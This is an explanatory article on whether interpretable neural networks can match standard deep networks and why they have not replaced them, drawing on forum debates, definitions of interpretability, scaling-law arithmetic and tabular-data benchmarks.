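# Do interpretable neural networks match standard ones, and why have they not replaced them?

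## What is the argument that interpretable networks would already be in use if they worked?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, which an automatic training procedure adjusts on examples until the outputs are right. Neural networks recognise images, translate text and run today's chatbots. Their developers can measure how well a network performs, but they usually cannot say what steps it takes to reach a given output. Designers build or train interpretable models so that people can read some specified part of the computation. Such models exist for tables of data, images and, more recently, language. Researchers disagree about whether they perform as well as standard networks, and the largest commercial systems still use standard networks.

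The argument from non-adoption is that if an easily understood network performed as well as a standard one, competition among laboratories would already have brought it into use. Nobody uses one at scale, so probably none is feasible.

### Weights, activations and loss

A network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of other numbers (a matrix) and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. For a small network with one hidden layer and one output, this is the whole computation:

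h_j = max(0, Σ_i W_ji x_i + b_j)

y = Σ_j v_j h_j

The x_i are the inputs, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and y is the output. The entries of W, b and v are the weights, which are learned in training and then stay fixed. The h_j are the activations, which the network computes for each new set of inputs.

The training loss is a single number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are on the training data. It does not depend on whether a person could follow the network's computation. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Gradient descent computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every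 weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times.

Nearly all current language models use an architecture (layout of layers) called the transformer. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, then alternates between two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which resemble the small network above, transform the numbers at each position separately. A final matrix converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. A transformer trained this way is the usual current example of a standard deep network, a network of dense matrix operations that gradient descent has trained for performance alone. "Dense" means that every number going into a layer can affect every number coming out.

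Anyone who has the file of weights can reproduce each of these steps exactly, but the file by itself is not an explanation. In a credit score that subtracts three points for each missed payment, the "three" is readable because it belongs to a named variable. In the small network, only the inputs have names, and the hidden units have none. Swapping two hidden units, along with the weights attached to them, leaves the output the same for every input. So does multiplying all the weights going into one unit by ten and dividing the weight coming out of it by ten. The position and size of a weight therefore mean nothing until one knows how it combines with the rest, and a single matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, borrows a description from his co-founder Chris Olah that such systems are "grown more than they are built".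 Developers set the conditions of growth but do not choose the structure that results.

### Reading a network afterwards, or building it to be readable

One of researchers' two broad responses to this is post-hoc interpretation, which explains a finished model with tools that played no part in its training. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes one such tool. The researcher gives the model one prompt, records the activations of certain components, and inserts them while the model is processing a second prompt. If the answer changes in the expected way, those components probably carry the information in question. Researchers have used this method to locate particular facts inside language models. But even when there is strong evidence that a concept is located in one part of a model, editing another part sometimes changes what the model outputs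 about it.

If a model is interpretable by design, the part that its designers meant to be readable can be understood without this kind of investigation. The credit score is a simple example. A more ambitious one is a network with a concept bottleneck, a layer of variables with human names ("has a red beak", "has webbed feet") through which every prediction must pass. The designer decides before training what will be readable and accepts any effect on performance. The argument from non-adoption concerns only models that are interpretable by design. Success at reading standard networks after training would not affect the argument, although it would make the question less pressing.

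### The premises

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Developers want performance, and they would also gain something from understanding their models. This depends on *who gains from an interpretable model, and who pays for it*.
2. They search widely for better architectures. How widely, and whether the search has taken in interpretable ones, largely settles *how strong the evidence from non-adoption is*.
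3. When a better architecture appears, they adopt it. The history of earlier replacements bears on this: *does the field adopt better architectures when they appear?*
4. No interpretable architecture has displaced the standard deep network. To see what lies behind that fact one has to compare the models themselves, on *tabular data*, on *images* and on *language*.
5. So probably no interpretable architecture matches the standard one. Besides the comparisons, this needs a reason: *why might a readable structure lower performance*, and *would any equally capable model be as hard to understand?*

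The claim that developers would gain from understanding their models has some support from developers. Amodei writes that many of the risks people associate with generative AI are consequences of opacity and would be much easier to address if the models were interpretable. *Black Boxes for Low Stakes, Interpretable AI for High Stakes*, by an interpretability researcher, goes further and predicts that completely interpretable models, which engineers could cleanly debug and make strong claims about the robustness of, would create a multi-billion-dollar industry even if they were only a tenth as efficient. No sales support this forecast yet. The researcher's own interpretable architecture is only slightly slower, by the researcher's estimate, but it does not deliver understanding because nobody has worked out how to define things like a "feature" or "simplicity" inside a network. If that is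 right, completely interpretable models are not in use because the concepts needed to build them are missing, and their absence is little evidence that interpretability reduces performance.

The argument also has a logical gap. Its conclusion is that no interpretable architecture matches the standard one, but developers adopt what is better. If a new architecture only equals the standard one's performance, a laboratory has no reason to rebuild its software and retrain its staff unless it values being able to read the model. The argument therefore holds only if laboratories want that understanding enough to justify the cost of switching.

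The argument could fail in several ways. If laboratories do not value understanding, or do not reliably adopt good ideas, then interpretable models that match standard ones may exist and go unused. If laboratories have hardly looked for such a model, its absence is weak evidence that none can be built. Someone may also dispute that interpretable models have fallen short. Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable language models, rejects what it calls the standard assumption that interpretability makes models less capable. Its *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that capability and interpretability both improved with scale across three orders of magnitude of training compute. That is a developer's claim about its own product, and a model can improve with scale and still trail a standard model of the same size.

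### Where the argument comes from

No one in the debate appears to have stated the version about competition outright. It is best read as an extension of an argument that the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made in 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. The post, *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, is a reply to people who want to replace large trained matrices with components that are easier to understand.

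1a3orn begins by imagining a world where general intelligence is possible only in connectionist systems, which are made of a massive number of simple, uniform units connected to one another. Animals there would become clever by adding units, even where bigger heads made childbirth dangerous, and flying species that could not carry the weight would pack smaller neurons more tightly. Engineers might scorn the approach as brute force and spend years hand-designing systems for vision, speech and translation. Then someone would write connectionist software, and within a handful of years it would outperform all of those systems. 1a3orn says this world looks exactly like ours. He treats the failure of "nature and man" to find another route to general intelligence, over millions of years and millions of working hours, as a reason to doubt that one exists, though not as proof. He challenges those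 who disagree to name a prediction that follows from their view.

1a3orn argues that matrices that update in lockstep are the easiest to understand of the connectionist systems known to be possible. Brains show that networks of spiking neurons can work, but their units fire at staggered times, which makes the computation harder to trace. In networks built into physical hardware, even reading the strength of one connection could be a major undertaking. 1a3orn adds that most of the difficulty comes from the material a model learns, not from the matrices, and concludes that substantially easier alternatives are probably "fake options" that distract people from interpreting the networks they have.

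The argument relies on a failed search, so its strength depends on what the search was for. Evolution and the engineers both selected for competent behaviour. Whether an outsider could read the mechanism mattered little to the engineers and had no bearing on evolution. Their failure is therefore evidence against intelligence built from hand-written rules, but much weaker evidence against interpretable networks, which are also made of many connected units, with restrictions on how they connect. A commenter on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, apparently 1a3orn, more or less grants this in a reply, welcoming modular designs with deliberate information bottlenecks as compatible with connectionism but expecting limits to how modular they can get. Other commenters question whether nature is good evidence at all. Someone who studied only animals might conclude that legs are the most efficient way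 to cross most terrain and never think of wheels, which living bodies cannot easily grow. Evolution also proceeds by small changes, which may put some designs out of its reach.

The most useful exchange in the comments is about whether a readable model that exists can also be found. One commenter objects that if interpretability research can succeed, then a network must be translatable into something more readable, so a readable version is possible. 1a3orn answers with decision trees, models that reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. It seems that any network built from the max(0, ·) function above can be rewritten as a decision tree that gives identical outputs, though the tree may be enormous. But an algorithm for growing trees might never have found that tree. 1a3orn expects that for many substantial tasks the search would take longer than the sun will last. "Feasible"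 in the argument from non-adoption therefore has to mean feasible to find, at a price somebody would pay.

Another commenter replies with the example of chess. For years programmers wrote evaluation functions by hand, using features of the position that people could name, and programs built this way played reasonably well until neural networks replaced the handwritten functions. The commenter thinks the older methods would have kept improving, only more slowly, and would bet on them mainly in a world where people had given up neural networks, since the networks give good results sooner wherever both are available. Nobody can check this guess, but it shows how a workable interpretable method could go unused permanently just because it is slower to develop than its rival.

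The competition version of the argument replaces "nature and man" with laboratories and their customers. This repairs one weakness of 1a3orn's argument, because a company, unlike evolution, has some reason to want a mechanism it can read. But competition can also work against readable models. One commenter on the post blames the present state of the field on an industry that is "racing to the goal" and taking shortcuts past scientific understanding. Another compares interpretable models to software compiled for debugging, which runs more slowly than the optimised version but can be inspected, and says researchers have committed entirely to speed. If they are right, even an inexpensive, workable interpretable design would lose to standard ones, and its absence would be no evidence that it cannot be built.

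### Two opposing starting points

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known critic of how unreadable neural networks are. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, he complains that nobody has any idea what is going on inside "the giant inscrutable matrices", and that graphs of where a transformer directs its attention don't help determine whether it was planning to kill anyone. 1a3orn reads him and others as implying that researchers should therefore look for a more readable paradigm. But Yudkowsky's list also gives reasons to doubt that this would help much. He expects the contents of the matrices to be so alien that they would translate poorly into human thought even if the numbers were no obstacle, and he doubts that detecting a dangerous plan in a moderately strong system would show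 anyone how to build a strong system without one. His later writing with Nate Soares repeats the complaint. In If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they estimate that interpretability research has achieved less than a thousandth of the understanding that a machine's designer has of its gears, though they admit they did not calculate the figure. If Anyone Builds It also asks whether intelligence is understandable in principle, and answers "Probably." Someone who accepts that answer can agree that no readable rival to the transformer exists and still attribute its absence to how people have chosen to build AI.

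The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues from much smaller models, used for decisions about parole, bail, medicine and loans. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she objects to training an opaque model and then a second model to explain it. In a passage quoted in Adrian Colyer's summary of the paper, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argues that the explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would be the same as the original and nobody would need both. She would rather people used a model they can read from the start. In slides from 2021, Rudin states that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, citing mainly tabular data but also computer vision. If she is right about tabular data, people still use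 opaque models there even though readable ones match them, so in at least one field, lack of use does not show that a model is inferior. That inference might still hold for language models, which are vastly larger and so have far more to make readable.

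## What counts as interpretable, and what counts as matching performance?

Rudin and Guide Labs both deny that interpretable models have to perform worse, but they mean different things by "interpretable". Rudin means models that a person can follow from input to output, such as a short scoring system. Guide Labs builds language models in which people can read the last step, from named concepts to the next token, but a transformer with billions of weights works out which concepts apply. "Perform as well" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the same accuracy on one dataset or the same quality at the largest scale anyone can afford. Interpretable models that match standard ones almost certainly exist on the loosest readings of both terms, but nobody has come close to building one that meets the strictest.

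### What a person might be able to read

People might be able to understand a model's learning algorithm, its final step from named variables to the output, its internal circuits, or the whole model at once. A circuit is the subset of a network's units and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. A model that is interpretable in one of these ways is not necessarily interpretable in the others.

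In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers call models interpretable without saying in what sense. He distinguished three properties: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. This depends more on the model's size than on its type. Lipton points out that a linear model with a huge number of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, could be less transparent than a compact neural network. A tree's size can be measured by its number of endpoints or by the number of steps to a prediction. A tree with twenty yes-or-no questions on every path has more than a million endpoints, so nobody can survey the whole tree, but anyone can follow a single prediction in twenty steps. *Interpretable ML Under the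 Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, one node of a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A linear model with thousands of named inputs can be decomposable even though nobody could hold all of it in mind. But these individual parts are also easy to misread. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

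Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but deep networks have no comparable guarantee. The proof doesn't make the trained model readable, because a linear model can still have a million weights.

A later survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treats these properties as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That does not follow from Lipton's definitions. A network with three hidden units is simulatable, because a person could work through it on paper, but it may not be algorithmically transparent, because gradient descent may reach different weights from different starting points. Lipton also thinks that choosing between a linear model and a deep network often means giving up either algorithmic transparency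 or decomposability. Deep networks can work from raw inputs that mean something to people, whereas a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to perform comparably. Those inputs make the linear model less interpretable, so it would be misleading to count it as an interpretable model that matches a deep network.

Researchers can test some of this on people, though there is no standard protocol. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability by the number of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. For decomposability, it used questions about how the formula behaves when one variable moves within an interval. Such tests suit short formulas, but nobody could answer such questions about a whole language model. So if "interpretable" means simulatable, size alone rules out every capable language model,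 and the argument from non-adoption adds nothing to that conclusion.

### Definitions meant for language models

Definitions for language models are therefore less strict. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) count a design as intrinsically interpretable if its readable components lie on the computation path, so that modifying them changes the output. They include hybrids in which some information bypasses the readable part through a side channel, and say that these trade some fidelity for capability.

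This category is broad enough to include mixture-of-experts networks, in which a routing step picks a few specialised modules to process each input. Developers already use that design in large language models, mainly to save computation. If it counts as interpretable, laboratories have already adopted such an architecture, and the argument's fourth premise is false. But a record of which module handled a token does not explain what the module did with it, and would satisfy few people who worry about opacity.

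Guide Labs has a more exact definition. Before a language model turns its scores into probabilities, every candidate token y has a score ℓ_y. In a model with an additive concept layer, that score is a sum:

ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the remainder that no concept explains. Suppose the token "goal" has a score of 6, of which "sport" contributes 4, "travel" contributes 1 and the remainder is 1. The definition has five conditions:

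1. Nativeness: the concept variables are part of the computation that produces the score. A label that someone attached afterwards does not qualify.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts what an intervention will do, within a stated tolerance. Removing "sport" should lower the score by about 4.
3. Validity: training has prepared the model for the kind of change the test makes. If the test blanks out a word, the model must have met blanked-out words in training, since otherwise its response may just be a reaction to strange input.
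4. Interpretation: the human description of each variable is accurate.
5. Coverage: the explained part accounts for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the developer reports the remainder. In the example, the share is five sixths.

An additive last step guarantees nativeness and exact agreement, because removing a term from a sum always changes the total by that term. Most of the doubt is therefore about interpretation and coverage. Guide Labs gives the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Intervening on it would still have exactly the predicted effect, but the label would be incomplete. Information in a variable beyond what its name describes is called leakage. The definition doesn't set a threshold for coverage. If the threshold were 10%, a model could qualify even if 90% of a prediction came from the unexplained remainder.

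Guide Labs states that inherent interpretability in this sense does not mean "total mechanistic transparency" and makes no claim about every neuron or attention head. A model could meet all five conditions even if nobody knew how its earlier layers classified a passage as being about sport. Such a model may be enough for an editor who wants to suppress a topic, but it would not be enough for someone who wants to rule out hidden reasoning in those layers.

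Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, set a stricter standard in two respects. They require the concepts to fully determine the output, which, taken literally, excludes any unexplained remainder. They also require the model to combine concepts only in ways its user can follow, so a rule with a thousand conditions fails even if every condition is clear. Their remaining premise is that each concept means the same thing in the model as it does to the user. Since users differ, the same model can be interpretable to a cardiologist but opaque to a patient. Barbiero and colleagues report that language models built on their theory match equivalent opaque ones, and conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design. Even if they are right, people may still be unable to read the circuits that compute the concepts.

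### Four ways to match

Equal accuracy on one task is the easiest kind of match to show, as when two models each classify 95% of unseen images correctly. But the designer of an interpretable model can pick named variables to suit the task, and some tasks are easy enough that many different models do equally well. A language model has to handle subjects that nobody listed in advance, so equal accuracy on one benchmark is little evidence that an interpretable language model would match a standard one.

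A harder test is whether two architectures reach the same loss with the same training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Researchers train both on the same text with the same compute budget, preferably at several budgets. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses standard next-token models as a reference curve and measures how far other kinds of language model depart from it, both in slope and by a constant factor. Other researchers express the gap as the extra training needed to reach the same loss. In the forum post *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, a researcher trained models with 500 million parameters and found that a variant intended to be more interpretable needed about 4% more data. Allowing for the experiment's caveats, the researcher estimates that the variant is between 15% worse and 10% better.

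Equal running cost matters to whoever pays to use the model. An architecture could train as efficiently as a standard one and still run more slowly, for instance if its structure suits current chips badly. Making up a loss gap with more training can also raise running costs. In Guide Labs' fits for standard next-token models, the best model size grew as training compute to the power 0.528. By that rule, a model trained with 3.6 times the compute would have nearly twice as many parameters, and so would need roughly twice the arithmetic for every token it produces. A developer could keep the model smaller and train it on more text, but would then need still more training compute.

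Finally, matching performance might mean equaling the best standard models at the largest scale. Only a few companies can afford to run that comparison directly, and everyone else has to extrapolate from smaller models. This is the kind of match that matters to the laboratories in the argument from non-adoption, but a hospital predicting readmissions has no reason to care about it.

### Converting loss into compute

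A small gap in loss can correspond to a large gap in compute. Over wide ranges, loss falls roughly as a power of training compute C:

L(C) = k C^(−α)

Suppose an interpretable architecture has a loss higher by a fraction g at the same compute, and that its loss falls with the same exponent. If it needs m times the compute to catch up, then

(1 + g) m^(−α) = 1, so m = (1 + g)^(1/α)

Guide Labs measured an exponent of −0.060 for its standard next-token models, so α = 0.06 and 1/α is about 16.7. For g, one can take the increases of 2.5% and 8% that Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, measured in two restricted versions of a small transformer:

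- 2.5% higher loss: 1.025^16.7 ≈ 1.5 times the compute
- 8% higher loss: 1.08^16.7 ≈ 3.6 times the compute

These multiples are the most useful way to express the extra compute that interpretability requires, because they can be compared with a budget. They are large because the exponent is small, so even a big increase in compute lowers the loss only a little.

These multiples are also rough, because the exponent comes from one family of models and the loss gaps from another, which has about 29 million parameters and was trained on a narrow set of school materials. The older *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimates the exponent at 0.050, which would raise the multiples to about 1.6 and 4.7. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), on deep learning theory, warns that slopes differ between experimental regimes and that a scaling law is a local empirical model, not a universal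 theorem.

The formula also leaves out irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so some loss would remain however much compute went into training. A more realistic curve has a floor:

L(C) = L_∞ + A C^(−α)

Guide Labs estimates the loss floor for its standard next-token models at 1.857. Suppose that both architectures share that floor and that the loss above it falls as compute to the power −0.15, which gives about the same slope as before when the loss is near 3. Closing an 8% gap then takes about 3.6 times the compute around a loss of 3.0, but about 16 times around 2.2, because less reducible loss remains. The simple conversion can therefore badly understate the compute needed for strong models. When Guide Labs extrapolated from small models to the 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B, its fit missed the loss by 0.47 without a floor and by 0.11 with one. If a readable structure raised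 the floor itself, no amount of compute would bring the model down to the lowest losses a standard model can reach.

How the multiple changes with scale matters more than its size in any one experiment. A developer with a constant multiple of 1.5 can use 50% more compute or wait for computing to become cheaper. If the cost of reaching a given loss halved every year, a multiple of 1.5 would put the interpretable model about seven months behind, and a multiple of 3.6 would put it a little under two years behind. A growing multiple is worse. Suppose two architectures start out equal, but loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.060 for the standard one and 0.055 for the interpretable one. After a thousandfold increase in the standard model's compute, the interpretable model needs 1.9 times as much compute to match it. After a millionfold increase, it needs 3.5 times as much.

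Compute multiples can change with scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculated how much compute developers could save by using a better rule for dividing it between model size and training data. The saving was 1.75-fold for models the size of GPT-2 and 4-fold for models the size of PaLM, a much larger language model. A test at one small size, like Kerce and Fox's, cannot show whether a penalty for interpretability would also change with scale.

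### Evidence for each definition

| Definition | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Readable learning algorithm | A proof of what solution training reaches, including on new data |
| Readable final step | Interventions on named variables have the predicted effects, people confirm the names, and the unexplained remainder is small |
| Readable internal circuits | People can describe the circuit behind a behaviour, and changing it alters that behaviour as they predict |
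| Readable whole model | People given the inputs and the model can work out its output in a reasonable time |
| Equal accuracy on one task | The same score on unseen examples, against a well-tuned standard model |
| Equal loss at equal training compute | Loss curves for both architectures on the same data, at several budgets |
| Equal cost to run | The same time, memory and price per answer, at the same quality |
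| Equality at the largest scale | A full-size trained model or, as weaker evidence, a multiple that stays constant over several orders of magnitude of compute |

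## Do interpretable models match deep networks on tabular data?

On many tabular datasets, interpretable models predict about as well as deep networks. But averaged over large collections of datasets, the best interpretable models still trail the best opaque ones, and the gap has probably grown since 2025. Tabular data has one row per case, such as a loan applicant, and one column per variable, such as income. Rudin argues, mainly from such data, that there is no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, she makes this claim most strongly for tables with meaningful columns, where she says deep networks and boosted trees often perform no better than much simpler models.

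Gradient-boosted trees dominated tabular data for decades, and deep networks have only recently caught up, according to *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). A boosted-tree model adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Nobody can read such a sum as a whole, so an interpretable model for tables has to compete with two kinds of opaque model, boosted trees and deep networks.

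### Additive models

A generalized additive model gives each column its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves. A common extension also adds surfaces over pairs of columns:

s = β + Σ_i f_i(x_i) + Σ_(i<j) f_ij(x_i, x_j)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here β is a baseline score, f_i is the curve for column i, f_ij is the surface for columns i and j, and p is the predicted probability. Suppose a lender's model has a baseline of −2.0, which by itself means a 12% risk of default. An applicant's two missed payments add 0.9, her income adds 0.2, and her combination of age and debt adds 0.3. The total is −0.6, which means a 35% risk. Anyone can look up each contribution on a plot, and no other part of the model affects the prediction.

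The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used method for fitting such a model. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, describe its procedure as cyclic gradient boosting. In outline, it works like this:

1. Give every case the same starting score, based on the average outcome.
2. For each case, compute the error: the true outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability.
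3. Fit a very small decision tree to these errors, using only one column. Add a small fraction of the tree's output to that column's curve.
4. Recompute the errors, move to the next column, and cycle through all the columns many times.
5. Fix the curves. Rank the pairs of columns by how much of the remaining error each could explain, and fit surfaces for the best few pairs in the same way.

Because each tree in step 3 uses a single column, the trees for each column add up to one curve. Ordinary boosted trees mix several columns within a tree, so they can't be reduced to one curve per column.

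The result is easier to read when it has fewer and smoother plots. Dimitriadis and colleagues' own model includes every pair of columns, so a table with 20 columns gives 190 surfaces. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the contours of EBM's surfaces are too irregular for a practitioner to check meaningfully against what is known about the subject. Koike's alternative restricts every surface to a single smooth hill. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and approached the accuracy of those with pairs. So even among additive models, the more readable ones seem to be slightly less accurate.

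### Short rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the user checks in order, stopping at the first one that applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present CORELS, an algorithm that finds the list with the lowest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

The person running the algorithm chooses λ. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm includes an extra rule only if that rule corrects at least 1% of the cases.

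Checking every list would take far too long. With 46 candidate conditions, there are about 91,000 ordered lists of three and 164 million of five, even before choosing what each rule predicts. CORELS avoids most of this work by proving that large groups of lists cannot beat the best one found so far. Suppose that list has three rules and misclassifies 33% of cases, so with λ at 0.01 its total is 0.36. Suppose also that four opening rules misclassify 33% of all cases by themselves. Any list that begins with those four must total at least 0.33 + 0.04 = 0.37, since later rules can't undo their errors. The algorithm discards all such lists without checking them. Once it has checked or discarded every list, the best one found is provably optimal.

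This guarantee covers only the training data and the candidate conditions that people supplied. Another list might predict new cases better, and so might a different kind of model.

### Recidivism, pneumonia and credit

In its best-known use, CORELS predicts from criminal records in Broward County, Florida, whether a person will be arrested again within two years. Rudin prints the whole model. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. CORELS took less than a minute to find this list of rules and prove it optimal.

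Rudin compares the list CORELS found with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that uses more than 130 factors and that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The two had similar rates of true and false positives. Angelino and colleagues also report comparable test accuracy. When they limited CORELS to age and prior convictions, it found the same list on all ten overlapping training sets, so the result does not depend on a particular split of the data.

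This is good evidence that COMPAS doesn't need its 130 factors, but weak evidence about deep networks. Rudin points out that experts designed COMPAS by hand, that it is not a machine learning model, and that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. She also cites two more relevant studies, in which standard and interpretable machine learning methods predicted recidivism about equally well across many definitions of recidivism and types of crime. But much of what determines whether a person is arrested in the next two years isn't in any table, so the methods may have performed similarly because none could do much better.

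In the best-known medical example, published in 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairwise terms to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They reported that it was as accurate as the best methods of the time. In the model, asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, although doctors consider it dangerous for pneumonia patients. The likely explanation was that hospitals had given patients with asthma more intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma at risk.

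An accuracy test could not have exposed this mistake, because the test records contained the same pattern. Correcting the asthma term might even have lowered the measured accuracy. A deep network could learn the same pattern from the same records, and its users would have no plot that showed it. So equal accuracy on past data can understate the value of an interpretable model.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and it won the FICO Recognition Prize. She reports that interpretable models performed no worse than opaque ones on FICO's data. Her report would be weak evidence on its own, because she took part in the competition and gives no accuracy figures, but a later benchmark by other researchers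 supports it on a different credit dataset.

### What large benchmarks find

For that benchmark, *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. They ran 16 kinds of model, trying up to 201 settings for most of them, and also tested blends of each model's best settings. EBM had a fair chance because its developers supplied the range of settings and it could train past the one-hour limit that applied to the other models.

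The results use Elo ratings. Each dataset counts as a match between two models, and a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%. With tuning and blending, EBM scored 1,292. LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, scored 1,532, and RealMLP, a neural network designed for tables, scored 1,569. These gaps imply that LightGBM would beat EBM on about 80% of datasets and RealMLP would beat it on about 83%. EBM was much closer to plainer neural networks, two of which scored 1,250 and 1,334. Linear models scored at most 919.

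An Elo rating counts wins and ignores their size. Erickson and colleagues also measured how much lower the error of the best model on each dataset was, averaged over all 51. It was 14.4% lower than EBM's, 8.3% lower than LightGBM's and 6.4% lower than RealMLP's. The average hides large differences between datasets, as these results for tuned and blended models show:

| Dataset and measure | Linear | EBM | LightGBM | RealMLP |
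|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default, GiveMeSomeCredit (AUC, higher is better) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.866 |
| Late shipping of online orders (AUC) | 0.722 | 0.743 | 0.741 | 0.742 |
| Bank customers leaving (AUC) | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.867 | 0.871 |
| Food delivery time (error, lower is better) | 8.27 | 7.41 | 7.37 | 7.41 |
| Activity of chemical compounds, QSAR-TID-11 (error) | 0.937 | 0.853 | 0.756 | 0.754 |
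| Objects in a sky survey, SDSS17 (log loss, lower is better) | 0.139 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.087 |

AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. On the credit data, EBM's AUC is 0.002 lower than LightGBM's, a difference no larger than the uncertainty in either score. On the chemical data, EBM is clearly worse, with an error 13% higher than LightGBM's. On the astronomy data, EBM does worse than the tree models but better than the neural network.

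Neural networks for tables can also be made interpretable without falling behind ordinary ones. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable network that came within 0.01 of a standard network on all seven datasets tested, using a measure of classification quality that runs from 0 to 1. XGBoost, another boosted-tree model, beat it on six of them, by as much as 0.942 to 0.878. All these figures come from the interpretable network's developers.

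Dimitriadis and colleagues had better results with additive models. They tested theirs on the 300 datasets of another benchmark, TALENT, without tuning its settings. It placed 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at classification. They then made the test harder by removing a connected region of the data from training and testing only on that region. On 18 of the 22 datasets where the comparison was informative, their model's performance fell by less than LightGBM's. The average difference was 0.25 in R², the share of variation that a model explains, but only about 0.10 without two of the datasets. If the finding holds up, an additive model could be the better choice where future cases differ from past ones, even if it scores lower on a standard benchmark.

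Since 2025, a third kind of opaque model, the tabular foundation model, has taken the lead. It is a transformer that developers train once, usually on millions of artificial tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table, it predicts the remaining rows without further training. In a 2026 ranking on TabArena's 51 datasets, *Thinking in Depth* (2026) gives the foundation model TabFM 1,883 points and LightGBM 1,483, so TabFM would be expected to win about ten times out of eleven. On BeyondArena, a newer collection of 142 datasets, Cheng and colleagues list a foundation model at 1,429, RealMLP at 1,225, LightGBM at 1,150 and the best linear model at 908. None of the 41 methods on that list is an additive model. Ratings from different rankings aren't comparable, so EBM's current deficit can't be calculated from these numbers. But EBM was already well behind LightGBM, and LightGBM is now well behind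 the leading foundation models.

Ten years ago, the argument from non-adoption could have led someone to conclude wrongly that deep networks were unsuited to tables, since boosted trees kept winning. Foundation models might also help interpretable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that takes in a table and produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass. A user can read the resulting model, even though nobody can read the transformer that produced it.

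### Why a simple model might be among the good ones

Rudin's explanation for the near-ties is the Rashomon effect. The statistician Leo Breiman used this name for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. For a class of models F and a loss L, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε }

If the best model in the class misclassifies 30% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that misclassifies at most 31% of them.

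Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin explains the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Take a class of complex models and a simpler class inside it, such as polynomials of high degree and polynomials of low degree.
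2. Suppose every complex model has a simple one close by, within some distance δ.
3. Suppose the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a complex model together with everything within δ of it.
4. Then the nearby simple model is also in the Rashomon set, so its loss is within ε of the best.

If several such regions fit in the set without overlapping, each has its own simple model. Proving that these models exist does not require finding them.

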